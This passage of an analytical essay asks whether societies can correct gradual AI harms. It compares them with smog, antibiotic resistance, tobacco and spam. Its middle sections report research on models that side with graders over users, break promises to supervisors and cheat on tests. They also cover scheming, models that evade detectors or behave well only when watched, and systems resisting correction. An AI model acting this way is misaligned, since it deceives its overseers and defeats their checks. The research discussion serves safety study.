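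Good measurements of climate change have existed since the late 1950s, but there was no cheap substitute for fossil fuels until recently, and there is still no authority that can make large countries comply. The position with gradual AI failure is nearly the reverse. Governments could restrict AI within their own borders, and people can still do most work without it, though at a growing cost. But no agency publishes a yearly figure for human influence over the economy, and there would be no equivalent of Logan's death count to persuade a reluctant minister.

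### Which harms people remember

These cases are a biased sample. People tell the story of the great smog because it has a clear beginning and ends with a law that worked. When a harm is never corrected, people eventually treat it as part of ordinary life rather than as a failure to adapt. Road traffic kills more than a million people worldwide every year, but few discussions of how well societies adapt to technology mention it as a failure.

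An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose societies corrected 30 of 100 slow harms in time. Historians and commentators remember 25 of those 30 as successes, but think of only 10 of the other 70 as failures. Anyone who reads their work will find 35 cases, 25 of them successes, and conclude that societies correct 71% of slow harms in time, when the true rate is 30%. Unlike the survivorship bias that Jedlička warned about, this bias can distort the record of a society that is doing well.

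*Late lessons from early warnings*, a two-volume report by the European Environment Agency (2001 and 2013), describes 34 cases, most of them hazards that people recognised early and dealt with late. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last forms of asbestos in 1999. Because the cancers appear decades after exposure, the first volume gives a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 more cases in western Europe over the following 35 years. Another case is the cod fishery off Newfoundland, which collapsed in 1992 after years of overfishing. The Canadian government closed it for what it hoped would be two years, and did not formally lift the ban until 2024.

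But *Late lessons* also has a selection problem. The agency wanted to learn from mistakes, so it mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be real and that governments had handled badly. Its list therefore can't be used to estimate how often governments act in time. Critics of the first volume asked about false alarms, where governments restricted something harmless. For the second volume, researchers examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged only four to be clear examples. This is some evidence that early warnings deserve more attention than they get, but it doesn't show how often governments heed them.

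Successful prevention is also easy to forget, which biases the record in the other direction. Programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed when the date changed to 2000. So little went wrong that many people decided the danger had been exaggerated, and it is still hard to say how wrong they were. If societies often prevent slow harms before anyone suffers, *Late lessons* and the popular success stories both omit those cases.

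Optimists cite leaded petrol, sulphur dioxide and the ozone layer as proof that societies adapt, but all three also appear in *Late lessons*. Both sides have the facts right, but the optimists focus on how each case ended, whereas *Late lessons* focuses on how long the response took and how many people suffered in the meantime.

A fairer test would start with all the warnings scientists had published by a fixed date, such as 1970, before anyone knew which were right. Researchers could then count how many of the real harms societies had corrected, and how quickly. The precedents in Clarke's essay, including the spread of farming, the colonisation of New Zealand and climate change, are all cases where people failed to reverse a change in time. Clarke suggests a more modest step than the test above, which is to look for cases where people succeeded under the same pressures.

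## Why adversarial harms are harder to adapt to than passive ones

Coal smoke did not change when Parliament restricted it, so smokeless fuel worked as well in London in 1975 as it had in 1956. Spammers, however, kept learning to get past new filters, so email providers have to keep improving them.

A harm is adversarial if its source changes to defeat countermeasures, and passive if its source does not respond to them. A passive harm can still grow. Britain's alkali works multiplied after 1863 because demand for alkali was rising, but the equipment that captured their fumes kept working.

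### Bacteria, tobacco and lead

A harm is adversarial if a countermeasure causes changes in its source that weaken the countermeasure. The definition cannot require intent, although the words "so as to defeat them" suggest it, because bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without a plan. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria in a patient, and any that happen to carry a protective gene survive and multiply. They can also pass the gene to other bacteria. Around 1960, doctors began using methicillin against staphylococci that penicillin no longer killed, and a British laboratory reported methicillin-resistant strains in 1961. *Public health evolutionary biology of antimicrobial resistance* concludes from the history of these drugs that doctors need new antibiotics to treat resistant infections, but that new antibiotics will not solve the problem alone.

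People can adapt to the rules on antibiotics as well. China introduced several regulations to limit resistance, but *Addressing antimicrobial resistance in China* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that they had very little effect. The paper examines how people and institutions responded to the rules, and emphasises perverse financial incentives. A hospital that earns money from the drugs it sells, for example, has a reason to look for ways around a limit on prescriptions.

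Some remedies provoke much less resistance than others. Handwashing and clean water prevent infections without favouring drug-resistant bacteria. A disease that is adversarial when doctors rely on antibiotics can therefore be nearly passive when a city improves its water supply.

Tobacco and lead are difficult to classify for a different reason, because the companies that sell these passive substances can adapt. In December 1953, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to tumours in mice, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and sought help from a public relations firm. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund research into smoking and health. For decades they argued that whether smoking harmed health was still an open question. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." In 2006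 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

Tobacco companies also adapted their cigarettes. Regulators measured tar with a smoking machine, and the companies lowered the readings by putting tiny ventilation holes in the filters. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or inhaled more deeply, so they took in much more tar than the machine had measured.

The lead industry fought restrictions mostly by disputing the evidence and going to court. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the makers of leaded petrol, was the leading American authority on lead for decades. He argued that the body coped with small amounts and that restrictions should wait for proof of harm. The EPA set limits anyway. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued, and an appeals court did not uphold the rules until 1976.

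But the lead industry could only delay the remedy, by lengthening the detection and decision stages of the response lag. Once refineries stopped adding lead to petrol, the remedy kept working. Bacteria can evolve resistance that makes an antibiotic useless after doctors have adopted it, so people have to repeat the whole process.

*Global action on antimicrobial resistance* (Pitchforth, Smith and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons for resistance from tobacco control and climate policy, because all of these problems are complex and need countries to coordinate. The comparison also suggests that passive and adversarial harms lie on a scale. A harm's place on it depends on how quickly a countermeasure loses its effect because of the changes it provokes. Smokeless fuel never lost its effect, antibiotics often lose theirs over years, and a spam filter can lose much of its effect in weeks. Foresight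 can move a harm further towards the adversarial end. Unlike bacteria, the tobacco companies could plan ahead, and they organised their defence ten years before the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking.

### How quickly a remedy wears off

A simple model shows how much the speed of adaptation matters. Its numbers are invented. Suppose a new countermeasure stops 90% of a harm, and its effect halves, steadily, over the time the source takes to adapt once. Defenders then replace it with another that stops 90%. If they do this every *r* adaptation periods, the average share of the harm they stop is

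0.9 × (1 − 2⁻ʳ) ÷ (*r* ln 2).

| Adaptation periods between replacements (*r*) | Average share of harm stopped |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 83% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 10 | 13% |

A defense that stops 90% of a passive harm would keep stopping 90% indefinitely. Against an adversarial harm, the formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides' speeds. Email providers who replace a filter every week against spammers who adapt every week stop 65%, and so do chemists who replace a drug every ten years against bacteria that take ten years to adapt. A slower harm therefore gives defenders no advantage if they are slower by the same proportion. If governments needed 13 years to revise a treaty, as long as they spent discussing autonomous weapons, and the source of the harm adapted every year, the treaty would stop only about 10% on average.

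The model's assumption that defenders can always find an equally good replacement is optimistic. Scientists discovered most of today's classes of antibiotic between the 1940s and the 1960s, and new ones have been hard to find since. The assumption that the source can adapt without losing anything is pessimistic, because a spammer who disguises a word to get past a filter also makes the advertisement harder to read.

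Early success can also mislead defenders. *Towards a complex systems model of evidence for public health* warns that evidence about fixed measures, such as higher cigarette prices, may be insufficient if it ignores how the system adapts. In the invented example, a trial run in the first few days would show an effect close to 90%, even if the average later fell to 13%.

### Where gradual AI failure belongs

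Proxy failure begins near the passive end of the scale. If a video service trains its recommendation system to maximise clicks and gets sensational videos, the system does nothing to stop the company from choosing a better measure. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release, so the developer decides when to retrain it, whereas spammers chose when to change their own tactics. An AI agent can still try another route when something blocks it during a task, but what it learns usually doesn't carry over to the next version unless the developer trains on the results.

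Retraining can itself produce adaptation that nobody intended, much as antibiotics do. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Other traits can spread along with the ones that earn the score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology, as a description of this process. In its simplest form,

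change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ mean(*w*),

where *z* is how strongly an answer shows the trait and *w* is the relative weight that training gives the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. The grader rewards confidence, but flattering answers tend to be confident, so one round of training gives them 1.5 times the weight of the others. The mean weight is then 1.1 and the covariance is 0.08, so flattery rises by 0.08 ÷ 1.1, or about 7 percentage points, to 27%. When Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation on language models, its estimates closely matched the changes they measured.

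The same process could make a safeguard less effective. If a developer penalises any cheating that a detector finds, training favours answers that don't cheat, but also answers whose cheating the detector misses. The developer can reduce this pressure by using the detector only to test finished models, much as doctors keep some antibiotics in reserve to slow the spread of resistance.

Christiano expects influence-seeking AI systems to actively oppose later attempts to correct them. Such systems could plan, so they would resemble tobacco companies more than bacteria. *What failure looks like* points out that if people give more responsibility to systems that seem harmless, seeming harmless becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Suppressing such systems requires an "epistemic advantage", meaning defenders must understand what a system is doing better than the system can disguise it.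 Christiano thinks the problem does not depend on any particular training method, because it could also arise if engineers improved an automated company by trial and error.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI system resisting correction, but companies and governments that gained from it might defend it, as the makers of leaded petrol defended their product.

### An experiment on pleasing the grader

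In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied one possible step towards an adversarial system. They asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers and users want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. They call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because graders are supposed to reward what developers want, so both kinds of model usually behave the same way.

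To tell them apart, the researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about the preferences of different parties. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but did not show AI models acting on it. Reward-seeking was then measurable as a gap:

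gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of that style when the grader prefers the opposite.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means that it sides with the users. The test must describe the conflict between the two parties because, in preliminary tests that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others probably shared it.

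The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices between those other parties changed much less, so they had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The shift toward the grader was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others.

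In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewarded completed tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the grader in the documents rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted completed tasks, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so their main effect was to make it much more honest when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

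All these o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. The fictional documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers had to revise their method extensively before it worked reliably.

They did check the method on models with known tendencies. When they had trained a model to please a particular party, the method usually identified that party. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for one of these models, compared with 33 for its original version. For the other, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

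A model that follows its grader is not necessarily an opponent, because developers can correct it with a better grader, at least in situations where it expects grading. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) warns that training against bad behaviour may change only what the model expects the grader to reward. The model could then pass every test and behave differently elsewhere, and developers would keep measuring an effect of 90% while the real effect fell. The paper's experiment cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal, as an influence-seeking system would.

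### AI as a tool that people can withdraw

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as an opponent. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine a robot sent to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and argue that defenders have several advantages. Developers can look inside an AI system and use AI to detect deception. If detection fails, safeguards such as financial controls and well-protected infrastructure remain.

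OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) offers some support for Narayanan and Kapoor. Working with Apollo Research, the company ran controlled tests of leading models and found behaviour consistent with scheming, which it defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. It then developed a training method that reduced this behaviour. The reward-seeking experiment also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. AI researchers can do something close to copying a model, changing what one copy believes and comparing what the two copies do, which health officials could never do with a tobacco company and its executives.

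The robot in the example fails openly, however, so its makers know they have something to fix. A system that behaves well whenever it expects grading gives its developers no such signal, so they can't rely on retraining as a remedy because they may not be able to tell whether it worked. Højmark and colleagues report that the training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

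Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is less confident that retraining will keep working. In *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to an interview with him, Patel (2026) reports that he thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could within a year be powerful enough to overthrow the government. If development is that fast, a few generations of models may not provide much time.

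### Comparing AI with spam

Email providers had several advantages over spammers. Defenders against gradual AI failure have some of these advantages today, but could lose them as AI becomes more capable and people rely on it more.

Mistakes still do little harm in many everyday uses of AI. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again, so developers can learn from large numbers of small errors. This advantage shrinks as people let AI systems make payments, run equipment or decide who gets a loan. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing AI systems whose actions people can reverse, which would limit the harm from more mistakes. But an operator who restores power after a blackout may be unable to undo the harm it caused.

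Large AI companies' interests partly match the public's. Customers do not want a coding assistant that cheats on tests and presents the work as finished, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent this. But a company that saves money by replacing its managers with AI is unlikely to complain that humans have lost influence.

Visible examples of the more worrying AI failures are scarcer than examples of crude ones. Users could report spam on sight, but nobody can tell from a single answer that a model is behaving well for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic, which developed the model, monitored its internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training sessions it sampled, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Gradual disempowerment is even harder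 to label, because each decision to use AI may be reasonable on its own.

A developer's control over the use of its model depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can inspect requests, refuse some of them and withdraw the model altogether. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then run or retrain a copy. Redwood Research's two cheating models started from published weights. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on aligning models or restricting access to them. Some of these defences can operate where the harm would occur. For example, an email provider can block a phishing message whichever model wrote it. No equivalent checkpoint exists for a gradual loss of influence over the economy.

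No one knows whether defenders will remain at least as capable as the systems they oversee. The engineers who built spam filters were as capable as the spammers and saw far more email. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people working with AI to keep a similar advantage, while Christiano fears that they will lose it unless automated defenders can be trusted. Højmark and colleagues study models' tendencies by altering the models' beliefs, but they are unsure whether this will work on more capable models, which might recognise the alteration and hide their real tendencies. In simpler tests, the prompt stated a grader's preference that conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted. Some models already treated this conflict as a trap and sided with the users or leadership. The researchers could see this in the models' written reasoning, but a model can also act on such a judgement without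 writing it down.

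## Getting used to harm instead of correcting it

All of these defences depend on somebody wanting to use them. The adaptation argument assumes somebody will, because its second premise is that people see the decline as harm while it is happening. But people can stop objecting to a harm that nobody has corrected.

A family living beside a noisy road might stop complaining because the council sent the lorries another way. They might also stop because they no longer notice the lorries. This is habituation, a weakening of the response to a condition that persists. Or they might decide that sitting in the garden was never much fun. That would be an adaptive preference, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get.

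Only rerouting the lorries is course correction. Habituation and adaptive preferences leave the road just as loud and remove the pressure to fix it. Complaints would fall in all three cases, so a council that looked only at complaints could not tell which had happened.

### Sour grapes

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, is the classic account of adaptive preferences. The title comes from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. A utilitarian who measures welfare by satisfied wants must say that the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since it no longer wants them. Elster rejected this because the fox stopped wanting the grapes only when it could not have them.

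People can also change what they want on purpose. A pianist who injures a hand might decide to take up teaching and work at enjoying it. Elster called this character planning. The pianist chooses the change and can explain it, whereas an adaptive preference forms without a person's control or awareness. Elster also thought that character planning tends to make people think more highly of what they have, while adaptive preferences tend to make them think less of what they can't have.

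Learning can also change preferences, and those changes tend to last. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the city will probably still prefer it after moving away. If people prefer whichever place they currently live in, their preference is adaptive.

Elster proposed a partial test. If people want to do something and are free to do it or not, necessity cannot have shaped the want. By this test, a patient who chooses an AI doctor when a human one works down the street is not adapting to a shortage of human doctors. If the last human doctor retired years ago, the patient's contentment is much weaker evidence that the AI doctor is good enough.

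### The widows of Singur

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used the idea to argue that satisfaction is a poor measure of welfare. People who have gone without something all their lives may not miss it, so a government that relied on reported satisfaction would conclude that they needed no help.

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. B. D. Lal and S. C. Seal surveyed the village of Singur that year, in what *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2022) describes as India's first survey of public health. According to Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, 45.6% of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows. No widow chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two words. Yet Indian widows tended to be especially badly off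 in both nutrition and health.

This striking gap proves less than it seems to. In Nussbaum's account, the claim that the widows were really in worse health rests on what researchers know about Indian widows in general, not on medical examinations of these women. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that household surveys in India often let one person answer for another. Some of the answers may therefore not have been the widows' own.

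Sen later found a similar pattern between regions. Kerala had the highest literacy and life expectancy of any Indian state, and also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had very poor schools and medical services, and one of the lowest rates of reported illness. A disease-by-disease comparison showed that Americans reported even more illness than people in Kerala. Sen concluded that people with more education and better medical care are more likely to recognise that they are ill.

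Comparisons between individuals give conflicting results. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although poorer people die younger. But a 2009 analysis by Subramanian and colleagues, summarised by Srinivasan and colleagues, found that people with no schooling were about 2.5 times as likely as those with post-secondary education to report having been ill in the previous 15 days. This suggests that deprivation does not always lead people to report less illness.

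It would be better to compare what people report with medical tests on the same people. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, did this for high blood pressure and lung disease and found that self-reports substantially understated both. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so many of the patients probably didn't know they had it, and the finding doesn't show that they had resigned themselves to being ill. The implication for the adaptation argument is much the same, though, because people don't demand a remedy for a harm they don't know about.

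### Who gets to call a preference adaptive

Nussbaum met women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them about health and hygiene. They then petitioned local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and would not have chosen to go back to living as before.

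But Nussbaum thinks Elster condemns too many preferences. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave up that ambition because she could not achieve it. Her change looks like the fox's, yet it did her no harm. Nussbaum argues that to explain why the women in Andhra Pradesh are different, we need to know what people have a right to, as well as how they formed their preferences. She therefore proposes a list of central human capabilities, including bodily health and political participation. On this view, people who were content to lose their political influence to AI would still have lost something important, even if they were rich and felt no pain. Elster's account would condemn their contentment only if it had formed in the wrong way.

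Several philosophers worry that the idea of adaptive preferences is easy to misuse. Donald Bruckner argues in "In defense of adaptive preferences" (2009) that many such preferences are rational, because people with limited options usually do better if they want something they can get. He would ask whether people endorse a preference when they reflect on it, however they came to have it.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader objects to the assumption that people who accept bad conditions cannot think for themselves. A woman who eats less so that her husband will keep supporting the children may know exactly what she is giving up. Khader criticizes a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change if conditions improved. Even then, she wants outsiders to treat that judgment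 as a suspicion to discuss with the people concerned.

Elizabeth Barnes makes the sharpest version of the complaint in her work on disability. Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, and others dismiss this as an adaptive preference. Barnes replies that the dismissal assumes disability makes life worse, which is what it needs to prove. If we discount people's testimony whenever we already believe their condition is bad, nothing they say could change our minds.

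This is a danger in arguments about AI. If a critic assumes that every satisfied user has merely stopped wanting what they can't have, nothing a user says can prove the critic wrong. People who once insisted on a human judge and now accept an automated one may have given up, or they may have noticed that the automated judge is fairer. Khader's last condition suggests a way to find out, which is to give people a better alternative and see whether their preference changes.

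### What people get used to

Habituation is easier to measure than adaptive preferences. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the paralysed people at 2.96. The paralysed people were clearly less happy than the comparison group, and the researchers interviewed everyone only once, so they could not tell whether anybody's happiness had recovered. Writers still often cite the study as proof that people get used to almost anything.

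Surveys that question the same people every year are better evidence. Andrew Clark and Yannis Georgellis used 18 rounds of a British survey and found that life satisfaction returned quickly and completely to its earlier level after a divorce or the death of a spouse, but not after unemployment. Richard Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans and found that the life satisfaction of people who had lost their jobs had not, on average, fully recovered even after they found new ones.

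If AI put many people out of work, they would therefore be unlikely just to get used to it, which supports the adaptation argument. But Clark found in an earlier study that unemployed people in Britain were less unhappy if more of the people around them were also out of work. Mass unemployment might then hurt each person less than unemployment does today, and discontent would understate how much had changed.

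People do not reliably get used to noise, either. Neil Weinstein interviewed residents near a new American highway four months after it opened and again a year later. They were about as annoyed as before and had become more pessimistic about ever adapting. People who sleep near traffic adapt partly. In a 2007 review, Alain Muzet described how they soon wake less often and complain less about their nights. But their heart rates can still jump when a vehicle passes, even after years, and asking them how they slept would not reveal this.

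Something similar seems to happen with unusual weather. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) analysed more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States. People posted less about an unusual temperature once it had become common in their area, and their idea of normal weather seemed to be based on roughly the previous two to eight years. But extreme temperatures still worsened the mood of their posts. People who grow up with the new conditions may have no earlier idea of normal to compare them with.

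People can also keep complaining after a problem has shrunk. David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers dots ranging from purple to blue and asked them to pick out the blue ones. As blue dots became rare, volunteers started to call purple dots blue. The same thing happened when they were asked to identify unethical research proposals. A society that fixed most of its problems with AI might therefore complain as much as before, because people would start objecting to smaller ones.

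### Two satisfied societies

Imagine two countries, Northland and Southland, that let AI systems decide applications for loans, housing and benefits. At first the systems get 10% of decisions wrong, and people in both countries think 2% would be acceptable. Ten years later, nearly everyone surveyed in both countries is satisfied. Northland has improved its systems, which now get 2% wrong. Southland's systems still get 10% wrong, but people there have come to regard that as acceptable.

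As a rough model, suppose that

discontent = actual error rate − acceptable error rate.

Discontent began at 10 − 2 = 8 points in both countries. It is now 2 − 2 = 0 in Northland and 10 − 10 = 0 in Southland. Satisfaction surveys measure only the difference between the two rates, so they can't distinguish the countries no matter how many people respond, but other evidence could.

| Evidence | Northland | Southland |
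|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Errors fall, then complaints | Complaints fall, errors do not |
| Experts review a random sample of decisions by the original standard | 2% are wrong | 10% are wrong |
| People rate a description of a wrongly refused loan | As harshly as ten years ago | More mildly than ten years ago |
| Some people try a service with 2% errors for six months | They notice no difference | Many do not want to go back |

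Reviewing decisions is the most direct test, but it works only while some people can still decide such cases well without AI. It also requires a written record of the original standard.

Researchers use fixed descriptions to compare how different groups answer the same question. In a study published in 2004, Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. Chinese respondents claimed more influence than Mexican ones. Both groups also used the same scale to rate descriptions of fictional people with different amounts of influence. After the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the Mexican respondents ranked higher. Repeating such a survey every few years with the same descriptions could show whether people were lowering their standards for how much influence they should have over AI.

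The trial service puts Khader's condition into practice, and the programme in Andhra Pradesh was a kind of unplanned version of such a trial. The trial could also show that Southland has nothing to regret. Its systems may decide in a minute what used to take officials three months, and people may think the speed is worth more mistakes. If they still thought so after learning the true error rate and trying the more accurate service, Bruckner would call their preference rational, and Southland would have made an informed choice to live with the harm rather than correct it.

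### When all the measures look good

In both countries, satisfaction is a by-product of how well the systems work and what people expect. Clarke considers a harder case, in which AI systems pursue satisfaction itself as a proxy. Reported security, health statistics, life satisfaction and economic output would all look excellent, because the AI systems would be working to improve those numbers. As the gap between the numbers and reality widened, the AI systems would also become better at persuasion.

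Clarke calls the result "genuine ambiguity" about whether anything has gone wrong. People who think the world is fine can point to statistics, while their critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better. This disagreement will make it harder for them to act together on the problem. Misinformation could make this worse even if it persuades no one, by dividing the attention of people trying to understand the problem.

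Clarke cites the colonisation of New Zealand as one precedent. Trade with the British at first made Māori better off in absolute terms, and most early contact was peaceful. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. By 1872 the British had gained substantial influence over the country's future. But the British were partly responsible for the ambiguity in this case. The English text of the treaty gave the Crown sovereignty, while the Māori text used a word closer to "governorship". Many chiefs did not knowingly accept what the British later claimed, so they are a poor example of people who saw the full terms and found them hard to judge.

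The optimists may also be right in some cases. Clarke gives the example of predictive policing software that is biased against people of colour. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked whether we would really prefer human bias alone, with higher crime and higher costs, to algorithmic bias with lower crime and lower costs. Clarke conceded that it could sometimes make sense to choose the algorithm, but added that each such choice might entrench the software or set a precedent for using more of it, a long-term harm that this year's crime figures would not show.

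### Users who approve of being misled

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about AI and human judgement from 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each of these. An AI model rated the conversations from "none" to "severe". A severe risk of distorted beliefs, for example, meant that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion or made up information.

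Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

The study also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely than average to get a thumbs up. So were those in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Most of these users kept believing them, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result.

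Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, such as by sending a partner a message the chatbot had written. Some later wrote "it wasn't me". The low approval is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Still, it suggests which harms users will report. When a message backfires, a thumbs down can flag the harm, much as a spam button flags spam, but someone who has come to believe something false will probably give a thumbs up.

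Developers use ratings like these in training, so misplaced approval could make later models worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a type of automated grader. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, such as requests for a moral verdict, generated up to 32 answers to each and used the preference model to select the best. The selected answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest, so the preference model did not favor such answers, as users appeared to, but using it did little to reduce them.

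The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started rating their conversations. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. The study covers one company's product and did not follow individual users over time, so it cannot show that users got used to harm. But it is evidence against the idea that people will reliably object when AI harms their judgement.

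### When people resist

Reactance theory, which Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, predicts the opposite of sour grapes. It holds that when people think someone is threatening or removing a freedom they value, they feel an urge to get it back. In one early experiment, students rated records and expected to choose one to keep. When they learned that one of the records was no longer available, they rated it more highly than before.

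Drawing on this theory, Jedlička expects some people to turn against AI systems that restrict their freedom, but he considers it equally plausible that others will come to prefer AI to human company. Reactance theory is therefore a reason to expect some resistance, but not to expect more people to resist than adapt.

A 2012 study by Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons suggests that people tend to resist a restriction while they might still prevent it and accept it once it looks settled. Participants who read that lower speed limits were certain to come into force viewed them more favourably than a comparison group did. Those who read that the limits would probably come into force, but might not, viewed them less favourably. If the same is true of AI, telling people that its spread is inevitable could weaken their resistance while it could still succeed.

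Reactance can also turn people against a remedy. In the early 1970s Miami banned detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water, while Tampa did not. Researchers found that women in Miami rated phosphate detergents as more effective than women in Tampa did. A government that restricted AI companions might provoke a similar reaction, because users would see which freedom they were losing and who was taking it. But people who hand decisions to AI one at a time do so voluntarily, so they may never feel that anyone has taken a freedom from them.

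## Competitive pressure and organised interests

People who see that AI is doing harm, and who mind, may still be unable to stop it. Premise 3 of the adaptation argument requires them to act together. This can fail because anyone who acts alone can lose out to competitors, and because people who profit from the harm can organise to protect their profits.

### Two firms that share customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competition could push firms to replace so many workers with AI that the firms' own profits fall. A firm that dismisses workers keeps all the savings in wages, but when those workers spend less, its rivals share the lost sales.

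In an invented example, two identical firms each make a profit of $20 million a year. A firm that replaces its workers with AI saves $9 million, but those workers then spend $12 million less on the two firms' products, so each firm loses $6 million. The table gives yearly profits in millions of dollars, with Firm A's first.

| | B keeps its workers | B switches to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its workers** | 20, 20 | 14, 23 |
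| **A switches to AI** | 23, 14 | 17, 17 |

Whatever B does, A earns $3 million more by switching, and the same is true for B. Both therefore switch, and each earns $17 million instead of $20 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information would not help, because the managers of both firms can already foresee this outcome.

In this simple version, with *N* identical firms, the trap exists whenever

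*ℓ* ÷ *N* < *s* < *ℓ*,

where *s* is what a firm saves by switching and *ℓ* is the total spending that its switch removes. More competitors make the trap more likely, because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. A monopolist would bear all of it and keep its workers. In the paper's full model, firms can automate part of their work, and each further task is harder to automate. With one set of illustrative values, firms in a highly competitive market automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

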